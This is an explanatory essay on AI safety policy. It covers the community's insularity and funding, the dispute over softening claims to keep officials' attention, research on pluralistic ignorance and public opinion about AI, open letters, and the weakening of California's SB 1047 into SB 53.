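Employers have the most direct control. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what staff could publish from around 2022, as they turned research into products. A former OpenAI employee described a review in which policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. The review affected which projects people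 took on, he said, because they saw little point in work that the company might never let them publish.

This is one anonymous account of one company, and it doesn't show how many governance proposals, if any, the reviewers stopped. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society argue more broadly that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes this argument from their introduction to a journal issue on AI and power, which also included the best-known study of the AI safety community.

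### Shared forums, funders and careers

Shazeda Ahmed carried out that study with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. They looked at four ways the community forms its views: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter greatly) and existential risk have merged into one community. They also argue that its ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

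A student might find the forums, take career advice from people who post there, win a fellowship that the same donors fund, and publish work on the forums, where a future employer reads it. At each step, the people judging the student have similar ideas about which dangers are serious and which remedies are realistic. A student who favours a remedy these people consider unrealistic can still write about it, but may find few readers and no funding for further work.

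*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the study by Ahmed and colleagues to warn that the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation could lead to intellectual monoculture. It proposes that researchers document their work publicly so that outsiders can challenge it. But Ahmed and colleagues described the community's culture without comparing its policy proposals with those of similar researchers outside it, so their study can't show that membership changes what anyone proposes.

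The concentration of money is easier to document. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder with roots in effective altruism, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is also its own main funder. People also move between the same few organisations. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. That centre's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre.

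An unusual proposal is more likely to find a backer when funders judge it independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten funders has a 10% chance of backing it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one backs it is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If all ten share the same opinions, the chance is still 10%.

People in AI safety have several replies to the criticism that their field is insular. One is that the community kept to itself partly because outsiders dismissed its work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics had dismissed work on AI alignment as "very fringe". Knowing an applicant personally also saves time, which matters to people who expect dangerous AI within years. And the community may disagree more than it appears to from outside. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews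 with AI safety experts, found that many held the traditional view that AI systems with the wrong goals might seize control, but it also found more opposition to such views than the interviewer had expected.

Funding has also become more varied. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government funding, from bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the EU, overtook philanthropy around 2023. A researcher whose proposal a foundation rejects can now try a government. But governments have their own priorities, as the renaming of the British and American safety institutes showed, and a ministry is unlikely to fund work on a measure that its minister has just denounced.

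### Paying for research or for advocacy

Some people in the community think funders favour the wrong activity, as Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that talks to officials about AI risk, and tells readers to discount his views for that reason.

Segerie argues that good measures already exist and nobody enforces them. The United States, for example, still doesn't require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, though the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned the idea. He thinks officials don't act because they don't believe in the danger, and he estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He also says that US AI governance employs about 3.6 researchers for every advocate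 because research brings more status.

The figure of 3.6 researchers per advocate comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington. In a 2025 series of posts, he estimated that 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates worked in the field in the United States. He was arguing for more advocacy, and the decimals make his estimate look more exact than it is, because many people do both jobs, writing a policy brief one week and presenting it to congressional staff the next. If 30 of the people he counted as researchers were really advocates, the ratio would fall to about two.

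Segerie would prefer one advocate per researcher, or even three. On Green-Lowe's figures, a one-to-one ratio would mean moving about 73 researchers into advocacy, and three-to-one would mean moving about 138. But the ratio alone can't show that there are too few advocates, because that depends on what one more advocate would achieve compared with one more researcher.

Segerie's evidence about persuasion is mixed. He cites experiments by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods tested, moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people, so funders are wrong to reject a second advocacy group as redundant. He may be right, but if each conversation achieves so little, advocacy is also expensive, and its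 value depends on whether small effects add up. His best example of success is Samuel Buteau, who worked alone in Canada for the campaign group ControlAI. Buteau persuaded members of Parliament from several parties to sign a public statement and prompted hearings on superintelligence.

The claim about status is also debatable. Segerie himself cites a survey from February 2026 in which leaders in AI safety named advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. Perhaps hiring does not yet reflect these priorities, or perhaps the leaders were thinking mainly of policy research.

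Segerie's main example of a funding failure is CAIP, which drafted a model bill in 2024 that would have required permits for the most dangerous AI systems and later failed to raise the money to continue. He thought its strategy sound and its results impressive, but he says he doesn't know the grantmakers' reasons and that they may have been good.

A member of Open Philanthropy's staff said they didn't think the organisation should fund every advocacy project they were excited about, because a grant had to meet a higher standard and another donor was sometimes more suitable. The organisation had still funded some policy advocacy, including work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. American tax law also discourages some grants, because private foundations face a penalty tax on money they earmark for lobbying.

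Advocacy is also arguably riskier than research. A bad research grant usually just wastes money, while bad advocacy can make AI a partisan issue or help pass a poor law that is hard to repeal. Segerie recalls that when a 2022 post urged more people to work on slowing AI down, readers of the forum LessWrong replied that outreach backfires when done badly, and that they would do it badly. He thinks this was probably reasonable at the time, but that AI policy is now partisan anyway and the existing rules are already flawed, though AI policy could still become more partisan and the rules could get worse.

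A funder might have refused CAIP because permits seemed politically hopeless, because advocacy seemed risky, or because another group seemed better run. Only the first reason concerns whether permits are feasible. But in all three cases one fewer organisation works on permits, and other researchers may conclude that experienced people consider permits infeasible, even if nobody said so.

### Softening a claim to keep a hearing

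Researchers who have funding still need access to officials. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that Segerie cites. Google alone had ten. A civil society group that gets a meeting has good reason to avoid claims that the official might find absurd.

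Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation, prepared by about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI. They wanted the submission to give them access to officials, and they worried that senior officials who disagreed with them about a particular risk would dismiss all of it. So the final text refers repeatedly to unacceptable risks without naming any, not even cyberattacks. CeSIA spent two weeks deciding whether to sign, pushed for the text to name the risks, and then sent its own submission instead. Segerie nevertheless calls the others thoughtful people who made a defensible bet about their audience.

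He admits to similar choices. CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake. When a reader urged him to restore it, he replied that nearly all of CeSIA's influence came through other channels and that the website mostly helped it gain access.

Segerie's team searched 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance to show how widespread the silence is. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them (about 34%). Only 32 discussed biological risks, 15 used "superintelligence", 15 used "artificial general intelligence", and one used "takeover".

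The team searched for exact strings of letters, which favours some words over others. A search for "cyber" will normally also find "cybersecurity" and "cyberbullying", while a search for "takeover" misses "take over" and other ways of expressing the idea. One reader used a language model to check each submission for concerns about losing control of AI and found them in 108, or 7%. Segerie then used another model to check 64 submissions that his team's software had tagged as discussing AI systems with goals of their own. He found that about nine, or 0.6% of all submissions, discussed extinction, human disempowerment or a superintelligence that nobody could control. Both counts may be right, because someone can worry about losing control of AI without expecting it to end humanity.

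Segerie interprets the low number as evidence of self-censorship, but the counts can't show that. Most of the groups may not share his fears, or may have come to discuss jobs or discrimination. Some weren't civil society groups; the reader quotes the African Union and South Korea's government AI safety institute. Detecting self-censorship would require comparing what each organisation wrote with what its staff believe. The joint submission is better evidence because Segerie knew the people involved, although it is only a single case.

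### The dispute over tactical moderation

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* attacked this kind of caution in October 2023. Connor Leahy, then chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, wrote it with a co-author who signs as Gabe. They had talked to many people who privately thought work on human-level AI should stop but considered a stop infeasible. These people advocated something milder and kept quiet about their stronger view so that others would take the milder proposal seriously.

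Leahy and Gabe argue that experts who stay silent about a measure because it seems infeasible help make it infeasible. Politicians who hear experts ask only for milder rules conclude that few experts want a stop. Anyone who does ask for one then looks eccentric, which gives other experts another reason to keep quiet. Leahy and Gabe say they have often been told they are a minority voice. They particularly object to researchers who praised responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, because Anthropic's Dario Amodei had used such a policy to present a moratorium as extreme. They tell researchers who feel constrained by the Overton window that "YOU ARE the Overton window", and they say that hiding one's beliefs in a way that predictably misleads people is lying.

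Many readers rejected that word. One said that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they don't hide their preference for $20. Others doubted that the people accused held the beliefs attributed to them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that many of them thought policies other than a pause could reduce the risk below 10%, the figure Leahy and Gabe had given for the danger of continuing. Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, added that it is hard to continue a discussion once one side accuses the other of bad faith without strong evidence. He also criticised ControlAI, which was then campaigning anonymously against responsible scaling policies. Its website later named Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as the campaign's director.

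Leahy and Gabe had called Christiano "the loudest silence". Christiano published his view the day a reader pointed this out. He thought a global, well-enforced pause would significantly reduce the risk but was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, and that a pause by the West alone would have more ambiguous effects. So he believed in something close to the policy they wanted, and feasibility was one of his reasons for not campaigning for it. He also had a substantive objection to the version a single government could adopt.

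Eli Tyre, who had talked to people in AI policy while evaluating grants, agreed with most of the post but not its framing. In his experience, people said things they believed, such as that AI might help someone build a biological weapon, and left out beliefs that would have damaged their credibility. He thought they would be lying only if an official asked them directly about an AI takeover and their answer implied a lower risk than they privately estimated.

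Even that standard is hard to apply, because outsiders can't easily tell how much experts conceal. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, answered "I don't know" to a question about apocalyptic risks from AI. People who watched the recording disagreed about whether he was hiding his opinion, avoiding the subject, or answering a question about timing. Critics of the community can therefore describe it in nearly opposite ways. Ahmed and colleagues describe a group whose ideas about existential risk have gained great influence, while Segerie describes organisations that rarely mention existential risk in public. Both descriptions can be accurate if members speak more freely on their own forums than to government officials.

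One argument for moderation is that officials have limited patience. Someone who spends a half-hour meeting with a minister's adviser talking about human extinction may not get a second meeting. A reader with experience of Washington reported never hearing of anyone who had persuaded a political professional with the argument about superintelligence, but had once persuaded one with the example of a terrorist group using AI to make a virus. A participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue about the dispute, said she once had complaints much like Leahy's and Gabe's, but became more sympathetic to people who work with government after moving to Washington. She still agreed that people who don't state their beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest.

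An extreme demand can also discredit a moderate one. If an official thinks that everyone who wants incident reports secretly wants to shut the industry down, the official will see a reporting rule as the first step of a plan they oppose. That suspicion is easier to believe because people making the two demands share funders and employers.

Many recommendations don't depend on agreement about catastrophic risk. Incident reports are useful to people who worry about fraud, hackers or a takeover. If 30% of officials would support reporting on ordinary grounds and 5% believe in catastrophic risk, an advocate who presents reporting only as a remedy for catastrophe can expect to persuade at most about 5%. Segerie accepts that this sometimes justifies staying quiet about catastrophic risk in a first meeting.

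He objects that an official who has adopted a rule without understanding the reason for it can't defend it when it becomes inconvenient, or adapt it when the technology changes. The official may also write the wrong rule. Someone who has heard only about hackers might exempt models that a company uses internally and never sells, although these matter most to people who worry about AI systems improving themselves. Segerie complains that, despite all the attention cyber risks had received, the American executive order of June 2026 left out biological risks and loss of control.

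Moderation therefore seems easiest to defend when the recommendation doesn't depend on the reason behind it, and hardest when the reason determines the details. It also helps if the advocate answers officials' questions truthfully. The joint submission fits the first condition poorly, because officials can't set a red line for a risk that nobody has named.

### The radical flank effect

Whether extreme demands help or harm moderate ones is partly an empirical question. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's extreme groups on its moderate ones the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines, who introduced the term, found in 1984 that moderate American civil rights organisations received more outside money as militant groups became prominent in the 1960s. The effect can also harm moderates if people associate the whole movement with its most extreme members. One defender of Leahy and Gabe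 invoked the effect in their favour without citing evidence.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, and they supported the moderate group more if the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderate group's description was the same in every version, but the group seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with it more. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

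Leahy and Gabe promoted a radical agenda through an ordinary tactic, publishing an essay. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that calls for a stop will make licensing look moderate, or to fear that they will discredit it. Observational research on climate politics offers somewhat more evidence that radical demands help moderate proposals. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman (2019) analysed American news coverage after the activist Bill McKibben began urging investors to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies, and found that milder ideas such as a carbon tax gained attention and legitimacy. Other events in those years could have caused this change.

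These results apply only partly to expert advice. The participants were members of the public who judged unfamiliar groups in a single sitting, while an official may deal with the same experts for years and know who funds them. The contrast that helped the moderates also requires two groups that people can tell apart, and if every expert made the strong demand, there would be no moderate group left to benefit. The results therefore support a division of labour, in which some organisations make the strong demand and others negotiate, more than they support Leahy and Gabe's request that everyone who wants a stop say so. Their moral argument for honesty doesn't depend on these results.

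John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested experts' credibility more directly. They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain finding to a call for a specific policy. His credibility suffered only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants, not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. So an expert can often advocate a policy without losing public trust, though some recommendations do reduce it. None of the six statements proposed anything nearly as drastic as halting an industry.

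How an expert describes the danger also matters. According to a professional advocate who replied to Segerie, the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in 2026 with about 3,500 people, comparing eleven harms from AI. Extinction resonated least, but reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did. This suggests that people need to see how a catastrophe could happen before they worry about it. An advocate could therefore talk about the danger openly and start with how it could happen. This would avoid both the silence that Leahy and Gabe condemn and the bluntness that their critics fear.

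Neither trial tested officials, whose reactions matter most in this dispute. Researchers could send the same recommendation to many legislative offices, add an account of catastrophic risk to a random half of the letters, and compare how many offices in each group agree to a meeting. This would test the claim that candour reduces access to officials. It would take much longer to test Segerie's claim that officials who never heard the real reason for a rule will abandon it under pressure.

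## Underestimated support and public silence

Officials judge support for a measure by what colleagues, lobbyists and constituents tell them, and rarely commission a poll. Researchers and company staff do much the same. They all misjudge support whenever people on one side speak up less than people on the other.

Suppose 100 people work on AI policy in some capital, and 60 would welcome a slowdown while 40 would oppose it. Half of the opponents say so in public, but only one in ten supporters does, because the others fear for their reputations. A newcomer hears 6 people speak for a slowdown and 20 against it, and estimates support at 23%. If the newcomer privately favours a slowdown, this low estimate is a reason to keep quiet too, so the next arrival will hear much the same thing.

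### Hidden views and mistaken guesses

Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for a state in which most people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. One possible cause is preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term for when people publicly state a preference other than their own because they expect social or professional penalties. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran describes a speaker who weighs a statement's effect on what gets decided, how others will treat them for making it, and the discomfort of saying something they don't believe. In a large group one voice hardly affects the decision, so the speaker mainly weighs their reputation against that discomfort. Kuran used this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Many citizens had applauded governments they despised, and few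 knew how many others were doing the same.

Colleagues who never discuss a subject may misjudge one another's views even though nobody has misrepresented their own. Preference falsification, in which people publicly express views they don't hold, can also occur without misleading anyone. Under a sufficiently hated government, for example, everyone may know that the applause is fake. Self-censorship in think tanks is related to preference falsification but milder, since an organisation that leaves a risk out of a submission hides its view without stating the opposite one.

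In classic studies of pluralistic ignorance, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reconstructs three of these studies, with 468 participants in total. Students consistently rated themselves as less comfortable, or further from the norm, than they believed others were. In the study about a ban on beer kegs, this misperception was associated with less willingness to act and more alienation.

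### How far off the guesses are

The best evidence about national policy comes from research on climate change. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults in spring 2021 to estimate the percentage of Americans who held certain views. They compared these estimates with polls from the same year that described each policy in the same words.

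| View | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Supports a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, offset by other tax cuts | 67% | 37% |
| Supports fully renewable electricity by 2035 | 66% | 40% |
| Supports wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Supports a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Between 79% and 88% of the sample underestimated support on each item. Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats, but both groups mistook majority views for minority ones. Education made almost no difference. People with doctorates were off by 27 points, and people who had finished twelve years of school without a diploma were off by 28.

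People who don't know a percentage tend to guess near 50%, which makes any large majority look underestimated. This tendency can't explain the whole error, because it would leave the average guess above 50%. But many answers clustered around 25% and 50%, so the finding that most people thought these were minority views is more reliable than the exact size of the gap.

The polls may also exaggerate support. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* reports evidence from list experiments in Germany and the United States. In a list experiment, half the participants see a list of harmless statements, the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one, and everyone says only how many they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has had to admit it. Even if true support for a carbon tax was ten points lower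 than the polls found, it would still have been 57%, compared with an average guess of 37%.

Sparkman and colleagues suggest several causes of the misperception. People overestimate how many others agree with them, update slowly when opinion changes, and generalise from their own state and news sources. They also argue that the misperception can be self-fulfilling, because people who think they are outnumbered talk and organise less, but their survey did not test this. A week before the paper appeared, President Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate spending law in American history, so the misperception had not stopped Congress from passing major climate legislation. It may help explain why the law relied heavily on subsidies and contained no general carbon tax, but subsidies are easier to pass for many other reasons.

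Politicians also misjudge public opinion, though they have more reason than the public to get it right. For *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) collected 3,765 surveys from American politicians, mostly state legislators and candidates, in 2012 and 2014. They compared the politicians' guesses about opinion in their own districts with a large poll. Average support for background checks on all gun sales was 84%, but the average guess was 48%, an error of about 36 points. The error was 18 points on banning assault rifles and 7 on same-sex marriage. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they actually were, and Republicans were further off.

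Politicians in districts with more support for a policy perceived more support, so they had a fair idea of how their district compared with others, even though they misjudged the level of support. Broockman and Skovron suspect that the error comes from which constituents contact politicians. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office.

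Staff who advise members of Congress did worse. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) surveyed 101 senior aides from 91 offices in August 2016, asking them to estimate public opinion in their own district or state. Of these aides, 91% underestimated support for background checks and 78% underestimated it for limits on carbon dioxide. Within each party, the aides' estimates mostly had no detectable relationship to real differences between constituencies. Only 9.6% of those invited took part, but they were fairly representative of congressional staff, except that Democrats were overrepresented.

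Aides who had more contact with business and conservative groups were less accurate. In an experiment within the survey, aides were also more likely to see a letter as representative of their constituents if it came from a business than from ordinary constituents. This is probably the most relevant finding of the three studies for AI policy, because most meetings with policymakers on AI are with companies.

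Officials may not always underestimate support for regulation. Every Democratic aide in the survey underestimated support for repealing President Obama's health law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. The Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* interviews political scientists who studied influential people outside elected office. They found a large tendency to assume that the public agreed with them, and less evidence of a general tendency to overestimate the public's conservatism. On that evidence, officials who dislike AI regulation will tend to think the public dislikes it too, while those who favour it will tend to overestimate its popularity.

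### What people say about AI when asked

Americans have become warier of AI. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that in June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. By May 2026, 71% thought AI was developing too fast, according to an Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

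Support for oversight is high in every recent American poll discussed here, but the questions differ considerably in the tradeoffs they present. In the spring of 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 adults how important it was that the most capable AI systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or more, and 48% answered 10. The question mentions no tradeoff, and the word "responsible" invites agreement. In the poll behind Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), which did mention a tradeoff, 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted speed, even if that led to mistakes.

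Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) includes the most direct question about a slowdown. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, published the poll, which surveyed 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it was proved safe. Respondents had first read descriptions of AI systems that outperform humans and a summary of the arguments on both sides, so their answers are better informed, but less like those of voters who have not read such material.

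Some of this agreement is weak. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular option, but 52% of them supported unrestricted development. Since both options had majority support, some people must have backed both. Respondents judged each approach separately, and people often agree to a reasonable-sounding proposal without comparing it with the previous one.

Differences in wording can make poll findings appear opposite. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, compares the Pew result with a 2025 Ipsos poll in which Americans were almost evenly split on whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The Ipsos wording probably made people think of the apps on their phones.

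Many supporters of a slowdown also don't expect one. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 67% thought that somebody would build superhuman AI and only 23% thought that something would prevent it. Given the support for a pause, at least three in ten respondents must both want a pause and expect superhuman AI. Low trust may explain part of this. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier polls and found broad support for regulation alongside doubts about everyone who might carry it out. In 2023, 82% of American voters said technology executives could not be trusted to regulate their own industry, and 63% of Americans thought government regulators understood new technology too poorly to regulate it. When Sargent and colleagues asked people whom they would most trust to manage advanced AI, the most common answer was "none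 of the above".

When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list, they usually mention the economy, immigration or the government itself. Through 2025, hardly anyone mentioned AI. The 2026 midterm campaigns made AI a more prominent political issue, but mainly in connection with data centres and jobs. People can support a measure in a poll without ranking it against their other concerns, but when they vote, they have to decide whether AI matters more to them than issues such as rent.

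A politician has to care about how many voters would change their vote over a measure, as well as how many support it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of voters favour a licence for frontier AI and 3% of those would change their vote over it, while 20% oppose a licence and a quarter of those would change theirs. Supporting the licence would gain the politician 2.1% of voters and lose 5%. A politician who opposes the licence in these conditions may understand public opinion well.

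By contrast, Verasight, a polling firm, argues that polls of all adults may understate the pressure on legislators to regulate AI, because voters want regulation more than adults overall do.

### The missing study

No study seems to have measured what officials or AI researchers believe other people think about AI regulation. Surveys have asked local officials, AI researchers, and the public for their own opinions, but comparing their answers can't show whether any group misjudges another. Pluralistic ignorance about AI regulation is therefore a reasonable but unproven guess based on other fields.

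The limited evidence comes from unusual sources. Eileen Yam of Pew told the podcast host Wiblin that she was glad to hear people say they had never realised how far apart the public and AI experts were. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. They expected the researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's. The researchers were much more optimistic about benefits, but they and the British public chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

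A good study would cost little. Researchers would ask congressional aides, company staff and academics the same question about licensing or a pause, then ask each person to guess how their own colleagues and the other groups had answered. Anonymity would matter most for company staff, who might otherwise give their employer's opinion as their own.

### A hundred people and their thresholds

Even if such a study found a hidden majority, people might stay quiet. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join something before that person will.

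In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 acts alone. The person with threshold 1 sees one participant and joins, which makes two and brings in the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 have joined.

If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the person with threshold 0 still acts, but nobody is willing to be second, so the process stops at one participant. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51.

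Let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. If x people have joined at one step, F(x) will have joined by the next, and the process stops when F(x) = x. In the first crowd, F(x) = x + 1 for every x from 0 to 99, so the number grows until it reaches 100. In the second, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so it stops after one person joins.

Suppose the 100 people work on AI and all privately favour a slowdown, but differ in how exposed they feel. A tenured professor might have a threshold of 0, and an employee with unvested shares a threshold of 80. The two groups hold the same opinions and have almost the same thresholds, but an observer sees a united profession in the first case and, in the second, one person whose 99 colleagues appear to disagree.

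But a profession in which 99 people actually oppose a slowdown would look just like the second crowd, so silence is poor evidence that support is either lacking or hidden.

The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that everyone sees everyone else and gives them all equal weight, but a Republican senator probably watches other Republican senators, and an engineer probably watches their own team. Thresholds can also change, since a serious incident may lower many of them at once and one dismissal may raise them again.

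An open letter can overcome the gap in the second crowd because the organiser collects names privately and publishes them together, so nobody has to go second. If people may sign on condition that enough others do, all 100 will sign, because each would join 99 others and no threshold is higher than 99. Nobody has to change their mind for this to happen, even though only one person would have spoken without the letter.

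### Four open letters

The Future of Life Institute published the first of the well-known AI letters in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, but that the letter lacked technical detail. Musk announced his own new AI company in July.

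In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and this time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too. The statement contained no particular policy measure. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September, and the Bletchley summit followed in November. The statement made the subject much easier for officials to raise, although ChatGPT had already begun to do so.

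The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, also from the Future of Life Institute, went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 100,000 people signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak, as well as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Over the following months, the federal government tried to restrain state AI laws. When Sanders and Casar proposed a ban eleven months after the statement, that summer's incidents had given them a more recent argument.

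Employees of AI companies published the fourth letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. Two months later, Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title. The letter may have made it easier for him to speak, since an executive risks less once staff have spoken first. But the breach of Hugging Face also happened that July and would have given him a reason to write the essay anyway.

### What a signature is worth

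Signing the superintelligence statement took almost no effort or risk for most of its 100,000 signatories, which is the usual objection to such letters. But an employee who publicly questions the pace of their employer's work may lose influence or a promotion. An observer can therefore learn more from the signatures of a hundred such employees than from a hundred thousand others.

Organisers can nearly always get more signatures by asking for less, but the signatures are then weaker evidence of what the signers support. The extinction statement attracted company heads because it committed them to nothing, and they went on building larger models. The pause letter specified an action and how long it should last, so its signatures were stronger evidence, but nobody who could have ordered a pause signed it.

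An open letter's list of names doesn't show how many people read it and declined to sign. Letters can even lead officials to overestimate support rather than underestimate it, by making a vocal group look like a whole profession. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers for their single biggest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risk, and far more named misuse or misinformation. This doesn't contradict the extinction statement, because someone who worries most about misinformation may still want governments to take extinction seriously. But an official who knew only the statement would probably have guessed much higher than 3%.

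The larger objection is that even widely known support does not necessarily change policy. Large majorities of Americans have favoured background checks on all gun sales for many years, and pollsters have reported this repeatedly, but Congress still has not required them. Opponents are organised and vote on the issue, and the Senate's rules let a minority block most bills.

Legislators sometimes change their votes when they learn what constituents think. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a single poll of constituents, or a few dozen telephone calls, changed how state legislators voted. A poll on AI licensing would have to compete with other influences on legislators, including Leading the Future's campaign spending.

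## How laws and company policies were redrawn to fit the climate

Outsiders rarely see the clauses that drafters remove because they expect opposition. But the earlier positions in California, at OpenAI and at Anthropic are public, so readers can compare what people asked for before and after the climate changed.

### California's second attempt

California state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote two bills on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

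The California Legislature's SB 1047 would have barred developers from training a covered model until they had a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely and promptly. The law Newsom signed, the Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), mostly requires developers to publish their safety practices and follow them.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
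| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and costly modifications of them | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | None |
| Release | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; developer publishes a safety framework and a report on each new model |
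| Audits | Outside audit every year from 2026 | None; large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | No new duty of care; developer answers for breaking its own framework or making false statements |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
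| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat | Up to $1 million per violation |

The gap in penalties grows with the size of the model. If the computing power for a training run cost $1 billion, a first violation of SB 1047 that caused harm could have brought a fine of $100 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, with revenue of $500 million.

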